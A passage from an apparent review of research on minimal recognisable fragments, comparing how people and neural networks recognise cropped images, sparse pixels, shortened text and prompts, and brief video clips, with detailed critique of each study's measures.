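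Matching the threshold also hides how good the model is, because any model can accept 81 percent of the fragments if its threshold is low enough. The researchers therefore measured average precision as well. They ranked all the test images by score, including images of other things. For each image that showed the class, they calculated what share of the images from the top of the list down to that one showed the class, then averaged these shares. If the only two eagles in a test rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

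The models had an average precision of 0.84 on whole objects but only 0.07 on human-minimal fragments. At a precision of 0.07, a list contains about 13 wrong images for every correct one, which is too many for the model to be useful for finding eagles. The score could still be above chance, because random ranking would score even lower if the fragments made up a very small share of the test images.

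The researchers then trained the models on patches similar to the minimal fragments, taken from other images. Average precision on the minimal fragments rose to 0.74, but the gap rose only to 0.20. They concluded that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked. They suspected that the missing processes are top-down, because the models passed information only from the image to the answer.

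### Two reasons for a small gap

A model can have a small gap because it recognises neither version of a fragment or because it recognises both. Average precision helps to distinguish the two cases.

After training on whole objects, the models mostly recognised neither. Their low precision shows that they barely distinguished the minimal fragments from images of other things, so their recognition had little room to drop. The models improved after training on patches, which suggests that much of this failure came from the unfamiliar format. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the models could not represent the necessary features at all.

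The gap of 0.20 after training on patches is harder to dismiss. The models could then pick out most minimal fragments, but they still accepted most of the sub-minimal ones. Ullman and colleagues see this as insensitivity to the details that people rely on. But the results from Casile and colleagues' patients suggest that a sub-minimal fragment can be enough for a viewer who already knows what to look for. A model trained to detect one class is in a similar position, so its gap may be small partly because it correctly recognises sub-minimal fragments.

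### Letting a network choose its own crops

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* raises a different objection. Ullman and colleagues measured both the human gap and the models' gap on fragments that people had chosen. Those fragments mark exactly where human recognition fails, but a model's recognition might fail somewhere else. The paper therefore repeats the search with a network as the observer.

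The researchers used BagNet-33, a modified version of ResNet-50. They chose it because it can process very small images, which standard networks are not built to do. Most of its filters cover a single position instead of a three-by-three block, so no unit in its last convolutional layer receives information from an area larger than 33 by 33 pixels. The search worked as follows:

1. Take the original pictures in colour, resize them and crop them to 224 by 224 pixels.
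2. Decide which ImageNet classes count as correct, and add up the network's confidence in them. The car had ten such classes, from "ambulance" to "sports car", and the eagle had two, "bald eagle" and "kite".
3. If the total for the whole picture is at least 0.5, make reduced versions of it, by cropping towards each corner or lowering the resolution by 20 percent.
4. Keep the version with the highest confidence and reduce it again.
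5. Stop when every reduced version scores below 0.5. The gap is the confidence of the last successful version minus that of its best reduced version.

BagNet-33 had an average gap of 0.99 ± 0.01 on the pictures from the 2016 study, and also a large gap on photographs from ImageNet. The researchers conclude that networks, like people, are sensitive to small changes, and that only the precise minimal features differ between people and machines.

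They also object to the word "critical". People did badly when Srivastava and colleagues gave them fragments that a network had selected, but nobody would conclude from this that people lack features critical for recognition. Modern networks also recognise objects well without the supposedly critical processes. This objection is fair for whole photographs. Ullman and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if limited to how people recognise minimal fragments.

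The new search follows the original closely in some respects but not in others:

| | Search with people | Search with BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | About 30 people per patch | One network |
| Pictures | Ten, in greyscale | Nine, in colour |
| Possible answers | Any name | 1,000 fixed classes |
| Criterion | Half of the viewers name it | Confidence of at least 0.5 |
| Branches followed | Every patch that passes | Only the best patch at each step |
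| Smallest input | No fixed limit | 33 by 33 pixels |
| Descendant used for the gap | Least recognised | Most recognised |

The last difference makes the result more impressive, because using the best descendant can only reduce the gap. The others call for some caution.

The average of 0.99 comes from only three fragments, compared with about 150 in the human search. The researchers dropped the picture of an eye because ImageNet has no suitable class for it. As the appendix to *Five points to check* explains, the network reached a confidence of 0.5 on only three of the other nine whole pictures, and the search could not start on the rest. The search follows one branch per picture, so it produced one fragment for each of the three. The ImageNet test is much better evidence, since about 60 percent of its 1,000 photographs yielded a minimal fragment.

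The search may also make the gap larger because it follows only the crop with the highest confidence at each step. It can therefore miss fragments on other branches whose confidence falls only from, say, 0.6 to 0.4. Searching every branch is feasible with a network and would show how common such small drops are.

If a reduced crop would be narrower than the 33-pixel limit, the program enlarges it to 33 pixels. The network then receives less of the object at a greater magnification, and the change of scale could contribute to the drop.

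Two other choices had little effect on the gap. It was similar when the researchers searched separately for each acceptable class instead of adding up the classes' confidences. It was also similar when they tried every crop position, one pixel apart, instead of only the four corners, although the crops were smaller, as expected from a search with more options.

It is less clear how far a result from BagNet-33 applies to other networks. In another experiment in *Five points to check*, researchers trained BagNet-33 and an ordinary ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. BagNet-33 reached almost 90 percent accuracy, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. When the researchers changed the surrounding lines so that this clue no longer worked, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well. The two networks had solved the same task in different ways, so they may also differ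 in the point at which they stop recognising an object and in how sharply recognition drops there.

### Confidence is not a share of observers

The human gap of 0.71 and BagNet-33's gap of 0.99 measure different things, although both lie between 0 and 1. The human gap is the difference between two shares of a population, while BagNet-33's is the difference between two outputs of a single system.

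An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so showing it a crop 30 times produces 30 identical answers and a recognition rate of either 0 or 1. Its confidence can fall between 0 and 1, but a confidence of 0.7 does not mean that it would name the crop correctly seven times out of ten.

Suppose two groups of ten observers look at a picture that shrinks in five steps. Each observer recognises the object perfectly down to a certain size and not at all below it.

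| Crop | Group A recognises it | Group B recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 100% | 100% |
| After 1 step | 90% | 80% |
| After 2 steps | 80% | 60% |
| After 3 steps | 10% | 40% |
| After 4 steps | 0% | 20% |
| After 5 steps | 0% | 0% |

With a criterion of 50 percent, the minimal crop in both groups is the one after two steps. Each observer has a gap of 1, but the gap for the whole group is 0.70 in group A and 0.20 in group B. Group A's gap is larger because seven of its members stop recognising the object at the same step, while the members of group B stop at different steps.

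A population's gap therefore depends both on how suddenly each member fails and on how much the members agree. The human gap of 0.71 partly reflects agreement between people, which testing a single network cannot measure. BagNet-33's gap shows only that one network fails suddenly at its own limit.

Casile and colleagues ran a closer human equivalent of a search with one network by looking for the boundary between minimal and sub-minimal fragments separately for each patient and picture. Recognition fell by 87 percentage points across that boundary, compared with 71 in the original study. Choosing the pairs for each patient makes a large drop almost certain, so the figure is weak evidence of how sharply human recognition drops in general. But it shows that the gap can grow when fragments are chosen for each observer, and the same applies to BagNet-33.

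The size of a gap in confidence also depends on how the network scales its output. The appendix to *Five points to check* uses a measure called the logit, which has no upper limit and so can still rank crops when the confidence of several is practically 1:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

On the picture of the glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002, or from 9.2 to −8.5 in logits. A common way to calibrate an overconfident network is to divide its internal scores by a constant. Suppose for simplicity that the network chooses between only two classes. Dividing by 4 changes the two confidences to 0.91 and 0.11, a gap of 0.80, and dividing by 10 changes them to 0.72 and 0.30, a gap of 0.42. The network would still accept and reject the same crops in all three cases, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign.

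With 1,000 classes the arithmetic is more complicated, and the division can also move some crops across the 0.5 line, but a gap of 0.99 may still partly reflect overconfidence. Anyone who reports a gap in confidence should therefore calibrate the network first.

A group of separately trained networks is the most natural substitute for a human population. Each network gives one answer per crop, and the recognition rate is the share of networks that classify the crop correctly. The definition of a minimal fragment in *Five points to check* allows for an observer made up of several algorithms, although the experiment used one. Thirty networks would give the same statistical precision as 30 viewers, and each could classify every crop of every picture, because earlier crops do not affect a network's later answers.

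The networks should differ in more than their random starting values. People have learned about horses from different horses, so it would be fairer to train each network on a different sample of photographs, and perhaps to include several network designs. If these networks stopped recognising most objects at the same step as one another, the group's gap would be comparable with the human one. If they stopped at different steps, the group's gap would be small even if each network failed abruptly.

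Researchers can use two easier substitutes, but each measures something narrower. They can shift or slightly brighten a crop many times and count how often one network still names it, which measures how stable its answer is. They can also calculate the share of different fragments that pass a threshold, as Ullman and colleagues did. That share describes a collection of fragments, so it doesn't show whether observers agree about any one of them.

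### The same networks on both kinds of fragment

*Five points to check* compares BagNet-33 on its own crops with other models on human crops, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.14 could come from the models as well as the crops. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* avoids this problem by testing the same networks on both kinds of fragment.

The researchers used greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They trained 16 networks of the same design, one for each patch size from 32 pixels wide down to 2. Each network processed every patch of its size, enlarged to a standard size, and classified the image from the patch with the highest score.

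The researchers first had to replace some of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classes so that fewer looked alike. With the original classes, networks that saw only small patches could not tell a car's wheel from a truck's, and tended to stop predicting one of the two classes. Whether a fragment is sufficient therefore depends on the alternatives, since a wheel is enough for "car" only if "truck" is not on the list.

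As the patches shrank, confidence fell suddenly for most images, dropping by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring sizes in 3,492 of 5,000. Accuracy averaged over all the images declined smoothly, because the sudden drops came at different sizes in different images. Averaging over observers hides individual drops in the same way in group B.

The researchers then looked for patches that closely match the human definition. A patch counted as minimal if its confidence was above 0.5 but none of the nine patches two pixels narrower exceeded 0.5. Each image had 51.5 minimal patches on average, or 20.6 excluding near-duplicates one pixel apart. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 from a minimal patch to its best reduced version. This search covered every patch position, so the large drop does not depend on following a single branch.

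The drop almost disappeared when the researchers gave the same networks the smallest fragments that humans can recognise. They used the aeroplane and the eagle from the 2016 study, the two pictures that fitted the networks' classes, and estimated the fragments' positions from the published paper. Confidence fell by only 0.11 on average from a fragment to its best reduced version, and by 0.3 at most. These figures lean high, because the researchers ran the networks for all patch sizes and kept the largest drop. Each reduction also removed about a third of the fragment's area, more than a two-pixel step removes from any patch wider than about 11 pixels.

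This is the best evidence that the choice of fragments matters, although two pictures are too few to settle the question. The confidence scores should also be interpreted cautiously. The networks sometimes gave high confidence to tiny patches with nothing in them, so the researchers replaced the scores of the wrong classes with typical values. Neighbouring patch sizes also use different networks, so some of the drop from one size to the next may come from the change of network.

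The researchers suggest that human-minimal fragments contain more information than their networks need. A network that chooses among ten classes has an easier task than a person who may give any name, so it might still recognise the sub-minimal fragments. If so, its gap would be small because it succeeded on both the minimal and sub-minimal fragments, whereas the 2016 models trained on whole objects had a small gap because they mostly failed on both. The study does not confirm this explanation, because it reports the drop in confidence but not the confidence before and after the drop.

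### Networks that learn from sketches

A network's design and training also affect how small its minimal fragments are. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) built networks whose last-layer units took input from areas between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They trained these networks on ImageNet, on photographs of animals and on more than 75,000 drawings from 125 classes. The drawings are useful because they contain outlines but no texture.

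The search started from images that a network classified correctly. The researchers cropped each image to 75 percent of its width and height at all four corners, enlarged the crops to 224 pixels and repeated this with every crop that the network still classified correctly. They did not set a minimum confidence or measure a recognition gap. Their results therefore show how small a fragment a network can still recognise, but not how suddenly recognition fails as the fragments shrink.

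Networks that could process larger areas at once could recognise things from smaller crops. A small patch of stripes or a short piece of outline is often ambiguous on its own, so a network that processes only tiny areas needs many of them. A network that can combine these pieces may need only the face to recognise a zebra. The difference was largest for drawings and smallest for animal photographs, where local texture is often enough.

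To test whether arrangement mattered, Farahat and colleagues added a second network that combined the features found by the first. The minimal crops became smaller, but not when the researchers scrambled the positions of the features before training the second network. The second network therefore helped by using the arrangement of features, which Ullman and colleagues had suspected models neglect. But the arrangements were fairly local. On the drawings, networks gained little from features covering more than 4 to 5 percent of the image, and the researchers found no evidence that any network captured the overall shape of an object.

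These results bear on the choice of BagNet-33, whose units each respond to an area 33 pixels wide. Given Farahat and colleagues' findings, a network with a wider view would probably recognise smaller crops, so its drop would come later. The findings also show that researchers don't need a network built for small images to run this kind of search, because they can enlarge the crops and use an ordinary network.

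The network with the widest view could recognise some crops that would also make sense to a person. When the researchers grouped its minimal crops of drawn horses by similarity, the groups included hair, legs and the side of the head. People can also recognise a horse from part of its head. The researchers did not test the crops on people, so this only hints that training on outlines might make the fragments models need more like the ones people need.

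### What remains of the 2016 claim

The 2016 conclusion is that models do not react to the small losses that destroy human recognition, and that they cannot recognise minimal fragments as well as people can.

The later searches show that models can fail just as suddenly as people, so a model with no sharp drop on human fragments may still have one on other fragments. They also make a sharp drop weaker evidence for a particular kind of processing. BagNet-33 has a drop of its own, even though it has no top-down stage and cannot relate distant parts of a picture to each other. A sudden drop therefore does not show that a model interprets an image as people do.

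Human fragments nevertheless mark a limit of recognition that other people share but the tested models do not. The human gap of 0.71 covers only pairs selected for a steep drop, which favours people. But when Gruber and colleagues showed similarly selected pairs to new viewers, who, like the models, had no part in choosing the fragments, recognition still fell by 56 percentage points. On human fragments, the average drop was 0.14 for the 2016 models and 0.11 for the networks in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*. The measures differ, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

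The corresponding test for networks would be to give other networks the crops at which BagNet-33 fails. If their recognition also fell sharply, networks would share a boundary that differs from the human one. Otherwise, each network would have its own boundary, and "the model's minimal fragment" would describe one trained network rather than networks in general.

The evidence on accuracy has changed less. The precision of 0.07 and the improvement to 0.74 both come from models about ten years old, and *Five points to check* did not test BagNet-33 on human fragments. In 2025, Casile and colleagues still wrote that state-of-the-art computer vision models cannot account for the human drop, but they cited the 2016 study, which cannot support a claim about 2025 models.

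### Current multimodal models

Apparently no one has published a test of a current multimodal model (one that takes both images and text) on the 2016 fragments. The list of follow-up studies on Ullman and colleagues' project page ends in 2021 and includes no such test. In the nearest recent study, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models did better than people at rapidly categorising heavily covered photographs. Covering an object can leave several separate parts visible in full detail, so this result does not show how the models would do on a single small, blurred crop.

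Such a test would take little work and would remove one of the main differences in how people and models are tested. A multimodal model can name an object in its own words, so researchers could ask it the same open question they ask people and score its answers by the same rules. They should show each crop in a new conversation, because having just seen a larger version helps a model as it helps a person.

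The original pictures have been public since 2016 and may be in the models' training data, with their labels. New pictures would avoid this, but finding their smallest recognisable fragments would require a new search with people. Many multimodal models choose their words partly at random, so asking one model about the same crop 30 times can produce a recognition rate between 0 and 1. That rate describes only the variation in that model's answers, so researchers would still have to test several models to find out whether they stop recognising an object at the same step, as most people do.

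## Giving people the fragments models need

Ullman and colleagues gave models the fragments that people had chosen. Other researchers have reversed the test and given people the fragments that a model needs, which may be crops, scattered pixels or a few words. People usually do not respond to these fragments as the model does, but this difference is not very informative if people cannot use the format at all.

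### Crops that flip a network's answer

Srivastava and colleagues looked for what they call fragile recognition images, which are regions of a picture where a slight change in size or position causes a large change in a network's output. This definition is broader than that of a minimal fragment, because a fragile region can be almost as large as the whole picture. It also includes regions that the network gets wrong but would get right after a slight change, and these were about as common as regions that it gets right but would get wrong.

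The researchers tried two kinds of change. A shift moves the region by one pixel, and a shrink makes each side two pixels shorter without leaving the original borders. There are several ways to shift or shrink a region, so they also distinguished regions where at least one way flips the result from regions where every way does:

| | Shift | Shrink |
|---|---|---|
| At least one change flips the result | Loose shift | Loose shrink |
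| Every change flips the result | Strict shift | Strict shrink |

A strict shrink region that the network classifies correctly is the closest equivalent of a human-minimal fragment.

Srivastava and colleagues searched 500 ImageNet photographs from ten broad groups, such as dogs, boats and furniture, with three networks. For each region size, the program classified every possible square and recorded on a map whether the network was right, meaning that the correct class was among its top five answers. It then found shifts by comparing neighbouring points on a map, and shrinks by comparing the maps for two slightly different sizes. Each photograph took about five minutes on eight graphics processors.

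ResNet was the most fragile of the three. When the squares were a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 8 percent of them were loosely fragile and about 0.4 percent were strictly fragile. Even at four fifths of that side, almost 2 percent of the squares could flip the answer. Squares that were already the size the network requires gave the same results, so enlarging the squares did not cause the effect.

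### How people see the same crops

The researchers then picked 40 shrink pairs at random, each with one crop the network classified correctly and a slightly smaller one it got wrong. They showed the two crops to separate groups of 20 online workers. The workers' success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56.

This mirrors the 2016 result, in which models had an average gap of 0.14 on human fragments. In both cases, the change that makes one side fail hardly affects the other. But the 14.5 and the 56 come from different tasks, since the workers chose from the ten broad groups and the network chose from 1,000 classes. If a smaller crop makes the network confuse one breed of dog with several others, it fails, but a worker who answers "dog" for both crops is right both times. Adding up the network's confidence in all the dog classes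 would have made the tasks more similar.

The measures differ too, since one is a share of people and the other is the output of a single network. The change in the image is also much smaller than in the human search. If a photograph's shorter side is 375 pixels, shrinking a crop a fifth as wide by two pixels removes about 5 percent of its area, while each step of the human search removed 36 percent. The result therefore shows that people are steadier than networks under tiny changes, but not that they would be steadier under larger ones.

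Even the 14.5 points may overstate the human reaction. Srivastava and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged the signed differences or their absolute values. If they used absolute values, chance alone would produce an average difference of 10 to 13 points, assuming 20 people saw each crop and 50 to 80 percent of people could name it. If they kept the signs, chance differences would mostly cancel out over 40 pairs, and the drop would be real.

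They also do not report how many workers recognised each crop. A small gap could mean that people recognised both crops or neither, and it would show that people have enough evidence where the network fails only if they recognised both.

### Few positions in common

Srivastava and colleagues also ran their search on six of the pictures from the 2016 study. At the same crop size, the network had an average of 13.4 strict shrink regions per picture, compared with 5.3 minimal fragments for people. The two maps overlapped by less than 6 percent in every picture.

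They give no chance level for this overlap, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If a picture is 50 samples wide and the crops are 20, the network's crops can take 961 positions. If 13.4 network crops and 5.3 human ones fell at random among these, the expected overlap would be about 0.4 percent. A single shared position would give an overlap of 5.6 percent. The reported limit therefore means that people and the network typically shared at most one position, though even one would be more than chance predicts.

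The human search also tried far fewer positions than the network search. Cropping towards the corners in steps of 20 percent can reach at most 144 of the 961 positions. This makes near misses likely, and on the maps a near miss appears as no overlap. Searching more positions could also explain why the network had more fragments.

A more informative score would measure how much the nearest human and network crops overlap. The examples suggest that the difference in location is partly real, since the network's crops of the eagle were mostly background. But in the ImageNet photographs, the fragile regions usually lay within the object's borders.

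### Five percent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues tested people on much stranger fragments. They showed four volunteers the top 5 percent of pixels, as ranked by backward selection, from each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, followed by the top 30 percent and the top 50 percent. The volunteers chose from the ten classes and saw no training examples.

| Share of pixels visible | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
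| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| 100% | About 94% |

The last figure comes from an earlier test of human accuracy on CIFAR-10, not from these volunteers. On the full test set, the networks classified 92 to 95 percent of images correctly from the top 5 percent of pixels, about as many as from whole photographs. They were also slightly more confident on average than with the whole photographs.

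The volunteers did better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Carter and colleagues think colour helped, since a few blue pixels suggest sky and therefore an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. But a person who could narrow every image down to three classes and then guessed would be right a third of the time. The volunteers were right less often, so they usually had less information than that.

These results are the main human evidence for overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues also report it on ImageNet, but there they relied on their own judgement of the fragments. Some of their examples would probably mean something to other people. One fragment for "giant panda" includes bamboo, and a person might well guess the animal from that. The patches of sky that were enough for a model to predict "traffic light" are a clearer case of overinterpretation.

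### Real patterns or a leaked answer

New networks can learn from the selected pixels alone, which is Carter and colleagues' main evidence that these fragments are more than a product of overconfidence. A ResNet18 trained and tested on those pixels reached 95.0 percent accuracy, compared with 95.2 percent for one using whole photographs. On ImageNet, an Inception network trained and tested on 10 percent of the pixels reached 71.4 percent, compared with 77.2 percent on whole photographs.

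The new networks may instead have learned from the choice of pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained classifier can infer the class from the location of the blanked pixels alone. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the problem formally. If *y* is the label and *x*<sub>S</sub> is the set of visible values, a selection method leaks the label when

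*p*(*y* | *x*<sub>S</sub>, the method chose *S*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>S</sub>)

In other words, the visible pixels become more informative once the observer knows how they were selected.

ResNet20's unusually high score on ResNet18's pixels, which already suggested a leak, is part of a wider pattern in Carter and colleagues' results:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on them | Accuracy of new networks of other designs |
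|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 92.5%, VGG16 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 94.9%, VGG16 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 92.1%, ResNet18 92.6% |

The new networks, whatever their design, scored about as well as the network that selected the pixels, even on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs. On the damaged photographs, a ResNet20 trained on the pixels ResNet18 selected scored 75.1 percent, the same as ResNet18 itself. An ordinary ResNet20 scores only 69.4 percent when given the whole damaged photographs.

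Random pixels avoid the leak. Networks trained and tested on a random 5 percent of the pixels reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy, so CIFAR-10 photographs contain real patterns that a network can pick up from very few pixels. It is unclear how much of the remaining 40 points or so comes from better pixels and how much from leakage. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes reducing leakage by filling the gaps with noisy estimates instead of a fixed colour, so that the network cannot easily detect which pixels are missing. Repeating the training with this fill would help separate the two effects.

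### Why this differs from adversarial examples

In an adversarial example, altered pixels lead the model to a wrong answer, whereas in overinterpretation the model answers correctly from surprisingly little evidence, and the visible pixels are unaltered.

An attacker has to construct an adversarial example, but the patterns that support overinterpretation are already in the data. A model that relies on them does well on a test set from the same source but may fail on photographs from elsewhere. Protecting a model against one problem does not remove the other. Carter and colleagues found nonsensical fragments even in a network that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial changes.

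The distinction is less clear in how researchers find the fragments, because backward selection searches for whatever keeps the model confident, much as an attacker searches for a change that alters the model's output. If the new networks succeeded mainly because of leakage, some fragments may depend on quirks of one network, as many adversarial examples do. Fragments that other networks also recognise without retraining are therefore the strongest evidence of overinterpretation.

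### Were the pixels a fair test of people?

The volunteers had never practised on scattered pixels, so their low score might reflect the unfamiliar format rather than a lack of information. Their results with half the pixels support this, because they failed on almost a third of those photographs even though each still contained a great deal of information about the object.

The networks succeeded even though they had not practised either, but the search had selected pixels that suited them. On a random 5 percent of pixels, ordinary networks scored no better than guessing, and training on such images raised their accuracy by about 40 points. Carter and colleagues did not give people similar training, so their study does not show how much people would gain from it.

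Other networks are a better comparison for the volunteers, since the search did not select the pixels for those networks either. A second ResNet18 scored 25.8 percent on the first one's pixels, only 6.6 points more than the volunteers on a similar set. The volunteers' failure is therefore weak evidence that people and the network have different concepts.

A better test would let people practise on several hundred sparse photographs with feedback, then compare their accuracy on selected and random pixels. If they reached 50 percent on random pixels, as trained networks do, the original score would reflect the format more than human vision. If they stayed near 20 percent, the claim that networks use patterns people cannot use would be more convincing.

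This objection mostly does not apply to crops, because they are intact pieces of a photograph, and both people and networks can recognise many objects from a partial view. The results from Srivastava and colleagues are therefore better evidence of a real difference between people and networks, but a narrower one. They show that a network's answer can flip when people see almost no change, but not that networks make confident decisions on crops people find meaningless. Testing that would require showing people only the smallest crops a network accepts, whereas the 40 pairs were a random sample of shrink regions.

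### Questions cut to a word or two

Text fragments can also be tested on people, because a word remains readable when the sentence around it is gone. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, as long as the model's answer stays the same. They also followed several deletion paths at once to find the shortest versions.

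They tested three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and shortened only one of them:

- In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. The researchers shortened the question.
- In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or is neutral. They shortened the second sentence.
- In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened the question.

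The shortened texts averaged about two words. For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still gave the right answer when only "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave the full and shortened versions to separate groups of people. They also asked people to choose between the shortened text and a text of the same length made by deleting words at random.

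| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, shortened text | Preferred the model's version to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD scores measure how many words people's answers share with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The models' answers were the same for both versions by design.

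The three SNLI rows are more informative together, because people who see one odd word may tend to answer "neutral" or "contradicts", which would keep those two scores high and lower the first. Averaged over the three classes, accuracy fell from 69 percent to 47 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. People therefore lost much, but not all, of the evidence in every task.

In one example, a paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The method first removed the word "Broncos" from the question. People could then no longer tell which team it meant, but the model remained about 90 percent confident. Feng and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the model's training, which did not teach it to become less certain when a question no longer makes sense.

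However, the word "did" is not the whole fragment, because the model was also given the paragraph. It may have picked the phrase that looked most like an answer and made little use of the question. Deleting the question entirely would test this, much like testing a blank image. If the model still answered correctly, that would show it can answer without using the question.

The shortened texts worked much better on a second model than the pixel fragments did. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the first model for 81.3 percent of them. With three possible answers, that is about 72 percent of the way from guessing to full agreement. The second ResNet18 got only about 19 percent of the way from guessing to the first network's accuracy. The text fragments are therefore better evidence than the pixels of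 a difference between models and people, because they reflect something that models share and people do not. The models may share a reliance on a flaw in the dataset, since earlier work had found that SNLI's second sentences alone are often enough to predict the answer.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing words. Feng and colleagues closed the gaps, while *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) replaced the missing words with a "mask" symbol. In one review masked this way, words such as "don't" and "off" were enough for the model to still classify it as negative. The sets of words the model needed were larger on average when random words filled the gaps, just as stricter ways of filling in the rest of an image tend to enlarge the fragments needed.

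### Minimal prompts for language models

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies the same idea to prompts, the instructions and examples that people give to a language model. The paper describes a program that shortens a worked example showing a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. The program splits the example into chunks, tries each chunk alone and then tries leaving each one out. It keeps any shorter version that still produces the same formulas for two test inputs, and moves to smaller chunks when it can't remove anything more.

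On average, six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters did not need 65 percent of the characters, with a range from 38 to 87 percent. They needed the formulas and labels such as "P1" and "C1" more than ordinary prose. This is easier to understand than a question reduced to "did", because a person who had to copy a format would probably also find the labels and formulas most useful.

The very short versions were often specific to one model. With random variation in the output switched off, the shortest example had about 29 tokens (words or pieces of words), and other models reached only about half the full accuracy with it. Another version, with about 63 tokens, worked for none of the other five models, but one with about 90 tokens gave those five models an average accuracy of 97 percent. The study used a single prompt, but its results are similar to those for pixels, where fragments that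 a search had cut down for one network rarely worked for another.

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, searched for deletions that improve a model's accuracy over a whole task. On six classification tasks, removing about half of a prompt that contained one worked example raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.6 to 77.5 percent. The researchers call the resulting prompts "gibberish" and found that human intuition was an unreliable guide to which words to delete. But the names of the possible answers often survived, and some shortened prompts are still clear, such as "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer".

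Models are much less accurate when the deletions are not chosen to suit them. In the same comparison, a general-purpose compression program removed 71 percent of the prompt, and accuracy fell to 55.7 percent. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted words from questions by fixed grammatical rules, starting with words such as "the" and "of" and eventually keeping only nouns and numbers. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and accuracy fell as the rules became stricter. These rules shortened the question itself, which a model needs more than a worked example, so the choice of words does not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that a successful search does not show that a model can understand any handful of words.

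A shortened prompt can still make sense. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. The rewrites averaged 4 to 25 percent of the original length, depending on the model and method, and produced similar outputs, although the similarity scores of 0.88 to 0.90 are hard to judge without the score for two unrelated outputs. Because the rewrites can use new words, they are not fragments. Juston and colleagues leave human studies to future work, and Alfageeh and colleagues did not test people either, so there is no equivalent yet of the human scores from 2018.

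Quiz questions are a fair way to compare people and models. *GRACE* (2025) is a set of questions whose clues run from hard to easy, and people and models try to answer as early as they can. The clues a person or model has seen when they can first answer correctly are a sufficient fragment, made of complete, readable sentences. A researcher could then give people the clues that were enough for a model, and give models the clues that were enough for a person.

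However, an early answer may come from wider knowledge rather than a different use of the clues. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, GPT-4o answered 44 percent of questions correctly from the first quarter of the text and 76 percent from the first half. The average human rate was 42 percent. To separate knowledge from the use of evidence, the comparison should include only questions that both humans and models can answer from the whole text.

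## The same test on videos of actions

A video fragment can be cropped like a photograph, but its frames can also be removed or reordered. It is minimal in space if people can't recognise the action in any smaller crop, and minimal in time if they can't recognise it when a frame is missing or out of order. A fragment can be minimal in both.

Fragments are especially useful for testing video models because many models can name an action from a single frame. If a violin is visible, a model that guesses "playing violin" will probably be right, so high accuracy on whole clips does not show that a model uses motion.

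### Two frames of mopping

*Minimal videos* (Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman, 2020) extended the image search to 18 short clips of people using objects. The researchers took two to five frames from each clip, about half a second apart, and cut the same 50 by 50 pixel square from each frame. The frames played in a loop at two per second. At each step, the researchers made new versions by cropping or blurring the clip, as in the image search, or by removing one frame. Thirty people saw each version, and more than half had to name both the action and the object for it to count as recognised.

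The search produced 20 minimal videos, each with two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels. On average, 71 percent of viewers recognised a minimal video, compared with 28 percent for the cropped or blurred versions and 16 percent for a single frame. In one clip of a person mopping, 69 percent recognised the action from both frames, but 3 percent did from the first frame and 6 percent from the second.

The second frame adds some picture content as well as motion. To separate their effects, the researchers showed both frames side by side without movement. Recognition averaged 27 percent, not significantly better than the 21 percent for the more recognisable frame alone. People therefore needed to see the change from one frame to the next. Showing more of the picture could also make up for missing motion. People could not recognise a small crop from a single frame of a violinist, but they could recognise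 a larger one.

Removing one of the two frames removes all the motion, while a crop removes about a third of the picture. The larger drop for time therefore does not mean that people depend more on motion than on shape.

### A network trained on rowing

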